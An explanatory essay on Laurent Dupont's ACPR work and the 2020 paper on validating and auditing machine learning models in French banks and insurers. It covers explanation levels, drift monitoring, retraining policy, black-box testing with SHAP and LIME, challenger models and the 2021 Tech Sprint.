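# Laurent Dupont on validating and auditing machine learning models in banking and insurance

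## The 2020 paper and the checks banks and insurers already made

Banks and insurers use machine learning to score loan applications, spot suspicious payments and prepare insurance quotes. In each case, an algorithm learns from data to produce a model that makes the predictions. For example, a regression algorithm learns a list of weights from records of old loans, and the bank applies those weights to a new applicant to estimate the chance of default. No person writes the weights, and those produced by more complex algorithms are hard to understand. Firms and their supervisors therefore need ways to check a model before and during use, and to audit it by having people who neither built nor run it examine it periodically.

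Laurent Dupont worked on these checks at the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), which supervises French banks and insurers. In 2020 the Institut Louis Bachelier, a French research institute for finance, listed him as a data scientist at the ACPR, and he wrote for its Fintech-Innovation Hub. His main text on the subject is *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020), written with Olivier Fliche, who headed the Hub, and Su Yang. In this June 2020 paper, they proposed how firms should validate machine learning models and how auditors should examine them. Dupont was the sole author of two later texts. *Gouvernance des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier* (Dupont, 2020) analysed the replies to the June paper, and *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence* (Dupont, 2022) reported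 on a 2021 contest in which teams tried to explain credit models that they could only query from outside.

The June 2020 paper is a non-binding discussion document, which the ACPR published to collect comments after a first report and consultation on AI in 2018. According to the ACPR's *Artificial intelligence* (2020), the press release that announced the paper, the workshops behind it ran from March 2019 to May 2020 with industry volunteers. Two banking groups presented models for screening payments, one against sanctions lists and the other for signs of money laundering. A banking group showed its credit scoring models, a consulting firm showed a platform for building models of default, and an insurer showed a system that fills in home insurance quotes for people who already hold another policy. The ACPR had stated in its call for applications that the work had no connection with its supervisory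 procedures, and Dupont and colleagues add that their descriptions are not an evaluation of the models. The volunteers were probably better prepared than other firms, so the workshops are more useful as worked examples than as evidence about the whole sector.

The consultation had 23 questions and stayed open until 4 September 2020. It drew 26 written replies, averaging 18 pages, from banks, technology suppliers, consultancies, trade associations and research institutes, supplemented by about ten telephone interviews. Dupont attributes the low number of replies to the breadth of the questionnaire and concedes that the ACPR should have made it clearer that partial replies were welcome. He also says some organisations did not reply because they did not object to the principles. In his 2022 report, Dupont wrote that the consultation had confirmed the paper's principles. This is a fair summary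 of the opinions expressed, but many of the respondents build, sell or use such models, and the analysis seldom gives counts, usually attributing a view to "several" respondents or to one.

### Internal models and the people who check them

A bank must hold capital, roughly its owners' money, to absorb losses. The amount depends on how risky its assets are. The bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and holds capital in proportion to that total. It can take the weights from a standard table or, if its supervisor approves, calculate them with an internal model that estimates, for example, how likely each class of borrower is to default. At the basic international minimum of 8 percent, a €100,000 loan with a weight of 50 percent requires €4,000 of capital. If the internal model lowers the weight to 25 percent, the bank needs only €2,000.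 A model that understates risk therefore saves the bank money at first but leaves it short of capital when losses come. Insurers can also use internal models to calculate their required capital.

Financial firms had surrounded such models with checks well before machine learning arrived. Dupont and colleagues describe three customary levels of internal control, for which a 2013 EU directive on bank capital laid the basis:

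- At control level 1, business units check their own work.
- At control level 2, managers oversee the units, or in more complex firms separate control and compliance teams do so.
- At control level 3, internal audit reviews from time to time whether the other checks function.

Staff who commit the firm to a transaction must also be separate from those who record and monitor it. In sanctions screening, for example, level-1 staff review alerts using a decision matrix and escalate the ones they cannot settle. A level-2 team can release the payment, reject it, or refer a possible namesake to the authority in charge of asset freezes.

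Risk models also undergo independent validation by a team that took no part in updating them. The bank in the sanctions workshop started from this practice and aimed for a formal validation once a year and after every significant change. Firms back-test their models as well, comparing past predictions with what then happened. If a model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of default, about 200 should have defaulted, so 350 defaults would suggest a fault in the model or a change in the economy.

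A bank often adjusts a model's parameters after poor back-testing results. Its model update policy lists the events that require it to report a change, such as an adjustment beyond a set threshold. Under EU rules, the bank needs the supervisor's approval before making the most material changes, but only has to notify the supervisor of lesser ones.

Dupont and colleagues argue that the same update policy can apply to internal models built with machine learning, because older internal models also fit their parameters to data, and some do so on a fixed schedule, as market risk models do with volatility. This is a reasonable argument about when to report a change, but it doesn't settle whether a supervisor could understand the model being reported. The workshops could not settle that either, because no participant brought an internal model. The authors had planned to cover internal models, but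 the candidates offered credit models instead. The two are closely related, since a bank can use credit scores to sort borrowers into the risk classes behind its capital calculation, but much of what the paper proposes for internal models is still extrapolated from credit models.

The respondents whose views Dupont reports disagreed on whether machine learning belongs in internal models. Some would let it make the predictions if the firm defines its use narrowly, justifies the choice of algorithm in writing, and ends up with a model that predicts better and is easier to interpret. Others would use it only during construction, to find business rules or new variables that people then build into a conventional model. European law seems likely to leave the matter to financial supervisors. According to the ACPR's July 2026 presentation to the industry, *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans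 le secteur financier*, draft European Commission guidelines keep internal models out of the high-risk class of the EU's AI Act if firms use them purely to calculate capital and for similar prudential purposes.

### Four principles

Control levels and validation teams settle who checks a model and when. For what to check, Dupont and colleagues propose four principles.

*Appropriate data management* covers the algorithm's training data, any processing of the data or of the model's outputs, and whether all this complies with privacy law, sector rules and standards of fairness. For instance, an insurer may choose customers for a sales campaign by their need for the product, but not by their ability to pay.

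*Performance* covers statistical accuracy and usefulness to the business. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, which for a credit model is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On business measures, the authors warn that an insurer which tunes a sales model to maximise revenue may build in the conflict of interest that regulation exists to prevent.

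*Stability* means that the model keeps behaving as it did when the firm approved it. Drift, a change in the incoming data over time, can undermine stability, as can a failure to generalise to cases unlike the training data. Re-training also causes instability, because the new version may give the same applicant a different answer.

*Explainability* concerns how the algorithm works and why it reaches a given result. The authors consider it the principle that most sets AI apart from traditional business processes.

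A firm usually cannot maximise all four together. The clearest conflict is between accuracy and explainability. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees can pick up patterns that a regression misses, but nobody can follow it by eye. In the credit scoring workshop, the bank measured the gain from such models with the Gini score, which is twice the AUC minus one. The gain was a few percentage points for household equipment loans, but reached 23 points for some models that had separated good and bad borrowers poorly. Frequent re-training helps keep a model stable by countering drift, but makes old decisions hard to reproduce unless the firm archives every version. One respondent in the consultation saw a conflict between data management and explainability, because privacy law limits how long a firm may keep the personal data it needs to explain past decisions.

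In the November 2020 slides *Explicabilité de l’IA en finance*, Dupont (2020) ranked a firm's options when accuracy and explainability conflict. The firm first builds a high-performing model and looks for an interpretable one that does about as well. If it finds none, it tries to close the gap with a challenger model, a second model for the same task. If that fails, it uses a hybrid of interpretable and opaque models. Only as a last resort does it keep the opaque model and explain it after the fact. In every case it should publish how well the best interpretable model performed, which would let outsiders judge how much performance was gained by using a more opaque one.

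In July 2026 the ACPR was still working out an audit method. Its four priority areas, which partly carried over the 2020 paper's four headings, were performance and robustness, explainability, fairness, and cyber-security and privacy. Fairness, which the 2020 paper had treated as part of data management, is now a separate area.

### Four levels of explanation

An applicant and an auditor do not need the same account of a model, so Dupont and colleagues grade explanations by depth.

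| Explanation level | Question it answers | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | How does the algorithm work, in technical terms, and what is it for? | Watch the outputs, or read an information sheet |
| 2. Justification | Why does the algorithm produce this result? | Simplify material from levels 3 and 4, or train the model to give reasons |
| 3. Approximation | How does the algorithm work? (an answer often reached by inference) | Apply explanatory methods to the model, or study its structure |
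| 4. Replication | How can one prove that the algorithm works correctly? | Read the source code line by line, and examine all the data and the model's parameters |

Suppose a bank refuses a loan. At level 1, the applicant learns that a model scored the application on income, debts and payment history. At level 2, the applicant learns that existing debts counted most, and perhaps that a smaller loan would have been approved. At level 3, an auditor sees how strongly each variable affects the score, for instance through SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the input variables according to their contribution. At level 4, the auditor can retrace every step from the data to the refusal.

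The scale applies to explanations, whatever the model. A decision tree allows a level-4 explanation if someone sets out every branch, but a person who merely states that it is a tree with certain inputs has given a level-1 explanation. The authors admit that a single scale oversimplifies. They choose the level by asking who receives the explanation and what could go wrong, and they suggest these levels for four uses:

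| Use | Who receives the explanation | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a solvency margin | Validation team | 4 |
| | Board and senior management | 2 |
| Offering compensation on an insurance claim | Customer | 1 |
| | Internal control | 2 |
| | Auditor | 3 |
| Filling in an insurance quote | Customer | 2 |
| | Internal control or internal auditor | 3 |
| Raising alerts for asset freezes | Compliance analyst | 1 |
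| | Internal control | 2 |
| | Auditor | 3 |

The team validating the solvency model needs level 4 because an error would directly affect the firm's capital. The board has to approve the model, and the authors think reasons are enough for that. The only risk they list for a customer receiving a compensation offer is dissatisfaction, so the customer needs only level 1. The auditor of the same system needs level 3 because they must also consider whether the insurer honours its contracts and what mistakes would cost.

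Few respondents wanted to change these levels, according to Dupont, and those who did mostly wanted more explanation. A customer unhappy with the sum offered would want to know why, which requires level 2. A compliance analyst would need level 3 to trust the alerts and handle them well, and one respondent asked for level 4.

The definitions drew more criticism. Respondents broadly accepted them, but many could not see how levels 2 and 3, which they thought most important, fit together. Because a justification may be only a simplified approximation, some suggested dropping level 2 or splitting it into a simple and a detailed form. Respondents also saw little use for level 1 and regarded level 4 more as a test of correct implementation or an audit trail than as an explanation. Nearly all asked for a worked example of each level.

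The complaint about levels 2 and 3 is sound because of how the levels are defined. Level 2 answers a "why" question, while levels 1 and 3 answer "how", so the scale mixes the kind of question with the depth of the answer. Dupont also uses the two words inconsistently. The June 2020 paper links "why" with auditing and "how" with the needs of staff and customers. His November slides reverse this, and his 2022 report returns to the original pairing. The unclear distinction between levels 2 and 3 matters in practice because the paper uses it to help decide whether auditors should read a model's code or test it from outside. Dupont reprinted the four definitions in 2022 without changing that distinction.

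### The kinds of model the paper covers

The paper formally covers every kind of machine learning used in finance, from regressions to deep neural networks and text processing, but its examples are much narrower. Several respondents objected that the examples all concerned tabular data, such as the rows and columns of a customer file, and left out time series, chatbots and the automatic reading of documents and emails. Dupont accepted part of this criticism, saying that the paper had concentrated on critical business processes and had not dealt with language processing, which the ACPR would include in later studies. Some respondents doubted that the explanation levels would apply to language models, since explanations of these models are often of little use and firms control them by checking their results.

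That doubt matters more now than it did in 2020, before generative AI was common in finance. At the time, Dupont and colleagues found that firms had introduced AI mainly into their less critical processes. In the speech *Intelligence artificielle*, Beau (2026), first deputy governor of the Banque de France, cited a 2025 ACPR survey in which almost all banks and insurers had AI in production.

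## Validating a model before and after it goes into use

Dupont and colleagues call for functional and technical validation before a model is launched and for as long as it is in use. Functional validation checks whether the model performs its task in the business process, follows the rules and keeps risk acceptable. Technical validation checks whether the data, the algorithm and the surrounding software work as intended.

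A system can run without software errors and still fail the functional check. In the home insurance workshop, the insurer's system at first ticked the option to cover valuables in every pre-filled quote, and 60 percent of customers unticked it. The insurer then had the model predict whether to tick the box for each customer. Data scientists looking only for software errors could easily have missed the original problem, so the authors want business and compliance experts involved as well.

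According to Dupont, the respondents to the consultation largely agreed. They thought that internal control departments should build their own AI skills, and that a black box in a critical process needs especially close monitoring. Some firms also run a pilot before launch, in which business users try the model on real work and the firm adjusts its parameters if necessary.

### How one bank validates a credit model

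The credit scoring workshop gives the fullest account of initial validation. The banking group had built new models for lending to businesses, for used-vehicle loans and for household equipment loans, where it wanted a decision within five minutes. Most of the models used gradient tree boosting, an algorithm that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The group validates every new or amended machine learning model for granting credit as follows:

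1. The credit team that designed the model sends the validation team a dossier with the technical documentation and all the source code.
2. The validation team studies the documentation and questions the choice of methods. It then re-runs the code that trains and tests the model, to see whether it gets the same results.
3. If part of the group also uses the model in its capital calculations, the validation team takes it to the group's Risk Committee. The committee approves the strategy, for example whether to hold risk constant or reduce it.
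4. Where the rules on capital models require it, the dossier then goes to the European Central Bank (ECB) for approval.

Dupont and colleagues are not quite consistent about the third step. They write in the main text that every deployment needs the Risk Committee's approval, but in the appendix they mention the committee only for models that feed into capital calculations.

Re-running the build is demanding because the validators need the same skills as the developers, but it can expose undocumented steps and results that nobody can reproduce. The consulting firm in another workshop had this problem with early runs of its default model and later solved it. A second run on the same data will also repeat any mistake in that data, so the validators still have to examine the data.

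They also have to judge whether the new model predicts well enough to be worth its complexity. The bank set a minimum Gini score for all its credit models and a higher one for those used for regulatory purposes. A rise in this score from 0.50 to 0.53 means the model correctly ranks a random pair of one defaulter and one good borrower 76.5 percent of the time instead of 75 percent. A gain of 23 points, the bank's largest, would lift a weak model from 0.30 to 0.53 and its correct rankings from 65 to 76.5 percent. Most of the redesigned models could reach the minimum, though not for some groups, such as younger applicants.

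Even a small Gini gain generally meant a significant fall in expected credit losses, according to the paper, which gives no amounts. The bank was still running the new models alongside the traditional ones and could not yet say how stable the new ones were or how often they would need updating. In each credit decision, the bank first applies fixed rules on matters such as age and excessive debt, which carry more weight than the score. An employee can then overrule the result in either direction. A better score may therefore improve the final decisions by less than the Gini gain suggests.

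### Drift, weak generalisation and retraining

A model that passes these checks can still become unstable through drift, weak generalisation or retraining. Dupont and colleagues found that firms rarely accounted for these causes in 2020.

A model can drift because the people applying for loans change, or because the same kind of person becomes more likely to default. Dupont and his co-authors advise firms to start by monitoring the input data, since drift often begins there. Choosing variables carefully also helps. In sanctions screening, for example, a variable that records whether a country is on a given sanctions list keeps its meaning when the lists change, while a variable for the country itself goes out of date.

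Developers try to detect weak generalisation by testing on later periods or different populations, but test data almost always differ somewhat from the data the model receives in use. The respondents considered selection bias especially hard to correct. For example, a lender has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted, so it has little evidence about those it rejected.

Because retraining can change the answer an applicant gets, several respondents preferred robust models and infrequent retraining. One supplier of machine learning systems told the ACPR that several of its bank clients routinely retrained on entirely new data without checking whether the inputs had changed. The supplier thought they should retrain only after significant drift or a loss of performance. Others thought careful retraining caused no instability. A firm can overlap the old and new training periods,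 test the new version against set thresholds, use SHAP to check that the same variables still matter most, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

To detect drift, the bank in the credit scoring workshop used the Population Stability Index (PSI), which compares the distribution of a population across bands at two dates. If *e* is a band's share when the bank built the model and *a* is its share now, then

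PSI = sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Suppose a credit model originally put 50 percent of applicants in its low-risk band, 30 percent in the medium band and 20 percent in the high-risk band, and the shares are now 40, 30 and 30 percent.

| Band | Share at build | Share now | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
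| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change and a PSI above 0.25 indicates a large one. This bank would probably take no action, even though its high-risk band has grown by half.

The index also can't detect a change in the default rate within a risk band. If the shares stay at 50, 30 and 20 percent but the default rate in the medium band doubles from 3 to 6 percent, the PSI is zero, because the formula doesn't include defaults. Back-testing would reveal the problem, but only once enough loans had defaulted. The bank in the workshop therefore also tracked its application and acceptance rates and the number of defaults over the previous three months. If one of these indicators triggered an alert, the bank looked for the cause and drew up a plan, which could include redesigning the model.

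One respondent regarded drift alerts as only a safety net, because they often come too late to avoid a period of worse predictions. Others pointed out that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If a sales model never places a certain type of customer among the 10 percent most likely to buy, staff stop making offers to those customers. They then buy less, and the model looks right partly because the bank acted on it. The reverse happens when a model correctly predicts that a customer is about to leave and an employee persuades the customer to stay. Back-testing would count the prediction as an error, and retraining would lead the next version to classify such customers as loyal. The respondents' remedy was to record what staff did, such as offering a discount, so that the firm can allow for it later.

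### Looking for the cases a model missed

Money-laundering and sanctions models are harder to validate than credit models because a bank may never learn that it let a criminal payment through, whereas a lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. The two banks in these workshops dealt with this problem differently.

In the sanctions workshop, a rule-based filter raised alerts and a neural network picked out the most sensitive ones, which went straight to the level-2 compliance team. This cut the level-1 analysts' work by about 10 percent. Because they no longer made the first judgement on some alerts, the bank would have had fewer human decisions to compare with the model's, so it had them keep labelling transactions in parallel with the model. Their labels help reveal missed cases and provide fresh training data. The bank also has to keep enough level-1 capacity to take back all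 the work if the model fails.

The other bank was looking for signs of money laundering. Its model scored all transactions alongside the existing rule-based software and sent extra alerts directly to level 2. Half of its training data was confirmed alerts that staff had raised by hand. The rules had scored many of these at zero, so the model could learn patterns that the rules did not cover. The bank decided against parallel labelling because its AI team judged that a sample with enough missed cases would be too large. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 unflagged transactions were suspicious, analysts would have to read about a million of them to find 100. The bank could instead have lowered the alert threshold or reviewed a fixed number of the highest-scoring unflagged cases, but Dupont and colleagues thought either would probably overload the staff.

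The bank's main measure of success was the share of alerts that led to a suspicious activity report to the authorities, and this share doubled after the bank introduced the model. The increase helps the people who review alerts, but it doesn't show how much money laundering the bank still misses. A system could raise this share by flagging only the most obvious cases.

The authors think that each bank's choice probably suited its circumstances. The sanctions model sorted alerts that a filter had already raised, so its analysts had far fewer cases to label. Dupont reports that respondents to the consultation were similarly divided. Several favoured parallel human work because it tests the model continuously and keeps staff in practice. One objected that it is expensive and sometimes impossible once the firm has retired the old system, and would use it only while the firm is building the model.

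### Can retrained models follow the ordinary update policy?

Experts usually decide when to adjust a traditional internal model, whereas retraining can change every parameter of a machine learning model automatically. The argument of Dupont and colleagues that the existing update policy can still apply has four premises:

1. Banks already fit classical internal models to data.
2. Regulation already requires back-testing and a process for updating parameters, so changes in the data already lead to changes in classical models.
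3. Banks already update some classical models on a fixed schedule.
4. A bank must report an update once it judges the resulting change to be material, whatever method produced the model.

If these premises hold, the duty to report doesn't depend on whether a person or an algorithm chose the new parameters. The respondents agreed, but wanted the bank to run the old and new models side by side during a change and document what the new one improves.

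The argument works well for occasional updates. In its early studies, the consulting firm suggested updating credit scoring and default models every six months, which leaves time for a review. The argument is harder to apply to frequent retraining. Recalibrating a regression changes the weights on a fixed list of variables, but retraining a set of boosted trees can also change how the model combines those variables. Some borrowers may then get very different scores even if the bank's total capital requirement hardly changes.

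Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose a bank retrains its model every month, each new version lowers its capital requirement by 0.5 percent, and a fall of 5 percent is material under its policy. If the bank compares each version only with the previous one, no change reaches the threshold, although the requirement falls by almost 6 percent in a year. If it compares each version with the last one the supervisor approved, the eleventh update reaches the threshold. The paper's conclusion therefore holds only if the policy is based on cumulative change. Preferably, the policy should also cover the effect on particular groups of borrowers.

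Review time can also limit how often a firm updates its model. The bank in the money-laundering workshop could retrain its model and put it into use within two or three days, far faster than an independent team could repeat a full validation. Some respondents concluded that where validation must come before use, as it does for capital models, firms may have to use only static models that do not keep learning.

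In their account of the sanctions workshop, Dupont and colleagues suggest changing the validation process instead, so that the bank validates the model's place in the business process once and repeats the statistical validation at short intervals, ideally continuously. They think this makes the distinction between initial and continuous validation less relevant. Dupont reports that one respondent called a lighter initial validation of machine learning models unrealistic. Banks' rules on model risk require independent review and a check by a second person, which do not fit into a short cycle, even when the model's risks are mainly operational.

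The disagreement is partly about different models, since the suggestion came from payment screening and the objection came from a discussion of capital models, where an error can leave the bank short of capital. A bank could also combine frequent statistical checks with a thorough first review. It could validate the retraining procedure in full, including the limits on how much a new version may differ from the old one, and then test each new version against those limits.

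The same concern appears in the respondents' split over using machine learning in capital models, either to make the predictions or only to help build a conventional model. One saw a basic tension between the need for fully auditable capital models and the appeal of AI as an approach that makes few assumptions and lets the data determine the model. Another suggested trying machine learning in credit risk models before making any wider change to capital models.

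### What supervisors now expect

The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It wanted such models to be explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity, according to its press release *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). The current edition, *ECB guide to internal models* (2026), differs from the 2025 edition only in omitting material on an unrelated credit risk estimate. The guide explains how the ECB intends to apply existing rules when it assesses banks' models, and it creates no new law.

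The ECB allows machine learning in capital models but uses the term more narrowly than Dupont and colleagues do. The ECB applies it to complex techniques that are hard to explain and that have many parameters, represent highly non-linear relationships or need large amounts of data. This definition excludes logistic regression but almost certainly includes the boosted trees from the credit scoring workshop. Other things being equal, a bank is more likely to have to classify a model as material if the model uses machine learning, and material models require stricter internal validation and more reporting to management.

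The ECB's position on initial validation is closer to that of the respondent who rejected a lighter check. Banks must validate every internal model before use and again each year, and a material change to an approved model requires a new initial validation. The documentation must allow a qualified outsider to replicate the model's development, much as the validation team did in the credit scoring workshop. Large and complex banks should place developers and validators in separate units that report to different senior managers.

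The ECB's approach to updates partly supports the 2020 argument. Machine learning models are subject to the same kind of change policy as other internal models, but the bank must add clear criteria for when a change to the machine learning technique counts as a model change. For market risk, the criteria must separate model changes from routine maintenance. The ECB generally expects banks to treat a switch from a largely traditional model to a mostly machine learning one as material. Banks must also identify any "dynamic" models, which can recalibrate or otherwise change on their own in response to new inputs.

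In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), which covers AI systems in insurance generally. In it, EIOPA calls for controls in proportion to the risk. The opinion adds no new rules but interprets existing ones on insurers' solvency, insurance sales, digital resilience and data protection, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025). In the consultation draft, EIOPA called for clear staff responsibilities, sound data governance, orderly records and meaningful explanations of results, according to the newsletter item *EIOPA Consults on Its Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management*. EIOPA addressed the final opinion to national supervisors, so its effect on a French insurer's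 validation team depends largely on how the ACPR applies it.

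## Auditing a model by reading it and by testing it from outside

Validation teams can usually get what they need from in-house developers, but auditors often can't, because a supplier may refuse to hand over its source code or the auditor may lack the computing power to run the model. Dupont and colleagues therefore give auditors two approaches. In analytical evaluation, auditors judge a model from its documentation, source code, data and structure. In empirical evaluation, they treat it as a black box, feeding it chosen inputs and studying the outputs.

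### Choosing between the two

Whether the auditor reads a model or tests it from outside depends on the explanation level the firm has set for it and on what material the auditor can obtain. Levels 3 and 4 require examining the model's internals, so the auditor reads the code and the resulting model, provided the firm can supply both with documentation. The authors want audits to concentrate on these models, because firms should have reserved the high levels for high stakes. At level 1 or 2, the auditor first checks whether so low a level suits the risks and legal duties of the business process before testing the model from outside. The check is needed because firms set the levels themselves, and a low one spares them a closer inspection.

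The rule is hard to apply as written because it relies on a model's "maximum" level, while the scale grades explanations, and one model needs different levels for different people. In the paper's table of four uses, the highest level is always 3 or 4, so an auditor would read the code in every case, even for a pre-filled insurance quote. The paper also lists methods such as SHAP as a way to reach level 3, yet describes them as especially suitable for models that need only level 1 or 2. In practice, the choice of approach will probably depend more on the auditor's access to the model than on the level. An auditor who can read a model also has good reason to test it, and the paper's summary recommends both approaches for audits in general.

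### What reading can and cannot establish

An auditor who reads a model can find faults that outside tests would probably never trigger, such as a badly written rule for a rare type of customer. This requires the firm to keep good records. Dupont found no common standard for these records among respondents to the consultation, but many had developed their own formats, which overlapped. These typically covered the code and its versions, the modelling assumptions, the training and test data, the choice among candidate models, the decision threshold, and the discussions with business staff that informed technical choices. One respondent thought an outside auditor should receive everything needed to re-run the model and measure its performance.

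Even then, much of the code comes from elsewhere. A simple logistic regression calls on several third-party libraries, and more sophisticated algorithms use more. Reviewing these libraries is difficult if they are open source and impossible if the supplier keeps the code closed. Dupont and colleagues conclude that levels 3 and 4 are hard to reach in most situations, especially when the audit covers the whole process of building the model. One possible remedy they mention is certifying standard components in advance, as already happens with security software. Certification would not cover the settings each firm chooses, such as the number and depth of the trees, and they want auditors to look closely at how the firm tuned them.

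Outsourcing makes access even harder. Dupont and his co-authors want firms to ensure that both they and the supervisor have the technical means and legal rights to inspect the code and models the firms buy. They also warn against buying a finished model without also getting the steps needed to rebuild it. Some respondents thought that demands for a supplier's code could go too far without helping the people affected by the model. Others pointed out that cloud AI services can change versions without notice, which prevents anyone from replaying an old decision.

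Full replication is limited because a person can reproduce a model exactly without understanding it. An auditor could have every weight of a deep neural network and still not know why it refused a particular loan. Some firms in the workshops wrote their algorithms in two or three programming languages, a technique engineers use for critical software. If the versions agree on every test case, a coding error in one of them is unlikely, but they could all share a bad design or bad data.

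### Explaining a finished model

Many methods for explaining finished models need only the model's inputs and outputs. Some explain a single prediction (local methods), and others describe the model's overall behaviour (global methods). The workshops showed that firms already used these methods widely in internal validation, and Dupont and colleagues see no reason why outside examiners shouldn't use them too.

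SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a shared gain among players. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 5 percent chance of default and one applicant 12 percent. It would predict 11 percent from her debts alone and 7 percent from her income alone. The credit each variable gets depends on which is added first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders.

| Order | Added by debts | Added by income |
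|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 11 − 5 = 6 points | 12 − 11 = 1 point |
| Income first | 12 − 7 = 5 points | 7 − 5 = 2 points |
| Average | 5.5 points | 1.5 points |

The two averages add up to the 7 points that separate her from the average applicant. The sum is easy with two variables, but the number of combinations doubles with each new variable. Seven variables give 128 combinations and 63 give more than nine quintillion, so SHAP has to estimate from a sample when the model is unknown. SHAP has a fast exact version for models made of decision trees, but it works by reading the trees, which an outside tester can't do.

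LIME instead runs many slight variations of one applicant's data through the model and fits a simpler model to the outputs. This works only if the original model behaves fairly simply around that applicant, and several respondents doubted LIME's reliability on anything but trivial models. The bank in the credit scoring workshop tried both LIME and SHAP and chose SHAP, partly because users found its explanations closest to those of the regression they already knew.

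A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the result, such as asking to borrow €8,000 instead of €10,000. Few respondents knew the method well. Some lenders disliked it because customers who learn what would change a decision might falsify their applications. That is a reason to be careful about giving counterfactuals to customers, but not to auditors, who can use them to check whether a model reacts to something it should ignore.

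All three methods describe how the model reacts. They can't show that 12 percent was the right figure for the applicant above, or that debts cause defaults. Several respondents noted that some methods explain two almost identical cases in completely different ways, or rely on highly improbable data, and they wanted firms to test whether the explanations are stable. An auditor can do this with little effort by repeating the explanation for a few very similar cases. This check is useful but not sufficient, because a developer can build a model whose explanations look harmless.

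### Testing with the examiner's own data

A benchmark dataset lets the examiner test the model on cases the examiner has chosen. The examiner can use real records, anonymised if necessary, generate artificial ones, or expand a small real sample with a generative model. Dupont and colleagues propose that supervisors use such data to measure performance, check explanations on unfamiliar cases and detect drift.

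Dupont reports that several respondents objected to this in external audits but accepted it in internal ones. They doubted that performance on artificial data meant much when the bank already had real test data from later periods and from customers left out of training. They also thought a supervisor's dataset might be larger and go back further than the bank's, which would make the comparison unfair. They believed the auditor should ask whether the bank made the best model it could from the data it had. Differences in format and meaning also create a practical problem. Two banks may both record "income", but one may mean a person's salary and the other the whole household's income. An internal auditor largely avoids these problems by using the firm's own data.

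The objection about richer data is fair if the auditor is judging the developers' skill, but much weaker if the auditor is judging whether the model is safe to use. A bank that has lent only in good years can't use its own records to test its model on a recession, but a supervisor with older data can. If the model fails that test, the developers may not be at fault, but the bank could still run short of capital.

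### Building a rival model

The third outside test is to build a challenger model for the same task and compare the results. The workshop on default probability gives the fullest example, although there the challenger helped to construct a model and not to audit one. A consulting firm offered banks a platform that uses machine learning to improve a conventional model in these steps:

1. The firm checks and prepares the data, then builds a logistic regression as the reference model.
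2. It trains stronger rivals, typically neural networks or random forests, which combine the results of many separately built decision trees. It compares several hundred candidates and keeps the best.
3. It looks for the groups of borrowers that the regression classifies badly. In the case studied, 80 percent of the prediction error came from 20 percent of the population.
4. It uses SHAP and LIME to show how the challenger reaches its decisions.
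5. A domain expert, usually from risk management, extracts simple rules for the badly classified groups in order to close as much of the gap as possible.
6. The regression and the rules together form the final model, and the challenger itself never goes into use.

The figures in the third step mean that the average error per borrower was 16 times as large in the difficult groups as elsewhere, so a few rules for those groups could improve the predictions a lot. The Gini gain was typically about 5 percent. The final model is also easy to explain, because a bank employee can give the SHAP values for the regression and name any rule that applied. The bank can drop a rule it dislikes, or go back to the plain regression at any time. But it has to monitor the groups covered by the rules more often than ordinary back-testing would require.

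This challenger's builders worked with the client and its data and had a platform designed for the purpose, advantages that a supervisor would lack. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that building a bank's credit model typically takes tens of employees several years, even though it has to work only on that bank's data. They also say that the supervisor's inspections, as then conducted, left little room for building a challenger, since inspectors only examined the existing model against the rules.

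The respondents were even more sceptical. One called building a challenger model illusory for an auditor with limited resources, because a model built quickly, perhaps without the bank's data, is unlikely to beat one that took the bank months. If the challenger loses, the auditor learns nothing, since it would probably have lost to a mediocre model too. Others mentioned the lack of standard tools for running a model outside the system where it was developed, and the time auditors would spend explaining differences between the two sets of results. They doubted that internal auditors would have the resources either. One alternative was to check whether the model's results match, within a set tolerance, what regulation and experience lead one to expect.

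These objections are strong against a challenger model meant to outperform the bank's, but a simple challenger can still be informative. If an auditor fits a plain regression in a week and it performs within a point of the bank's opaque model, the bank will struggle to justify the extra complexity, and the ECB now expects that justification for capital models. A challenger that performs worse overall may also do better for one group of borrowers, which gives the auditor a reason to examine how the bank's model handles that group. Both uses require access to the bank's data. One respondent with experience of documents and other unstructured data thought challengers were feasible for tabular data but preferred benchmark data for text.

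### The 2021 Tech Sprint

The ACPR tried out black-box auditing in June and July 2021. Four lenders volunteered models that predicted which personal loans would go bad, and spent about six months preparing them with the ACPR. They trained the models on real data. The contestants, who came from technology firms, banks, universities and elsewhere, could not see the models or the training data. They could only send in the details of one or more customers and get back predictions, using realistic, anonymised test records from the lenders. There were two sessions of two days each, with about a dozen teams presenting in each session. Dupont revealed the contents of the boxes in his report:

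| Box | Input variables | Models inside |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Boosted trees; a neural network; a combination of boosted trees and a random forest |
| B | 63 | A regulatory model made of several logistic regressions; two random forests with different training data |
| C | 322 | A random forest |
| D | 8 | Boosted trees; a combination of three boosted-tree models |

The teams had to explain individual predictions and each model's overall behaviour. Assessing fairness was optional, and the ACPR excluded how accurate the models were and whether their predictions were justified. SHAP was the most prominent method. Many teams also trained a simple surrogate model to imitate the black box. This requires many queries and gains little if the black box is itself a simple model.

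The teams were fairly good at finding which variables mattered and how predictions responded to them. One team noticed that predicted risk levelled off for loans longer than ten years and suspected, but could not prove, that the training data contained few such loans. Some tried implausible customers, such as a 50-year-old student, and found that these could have significant effects.

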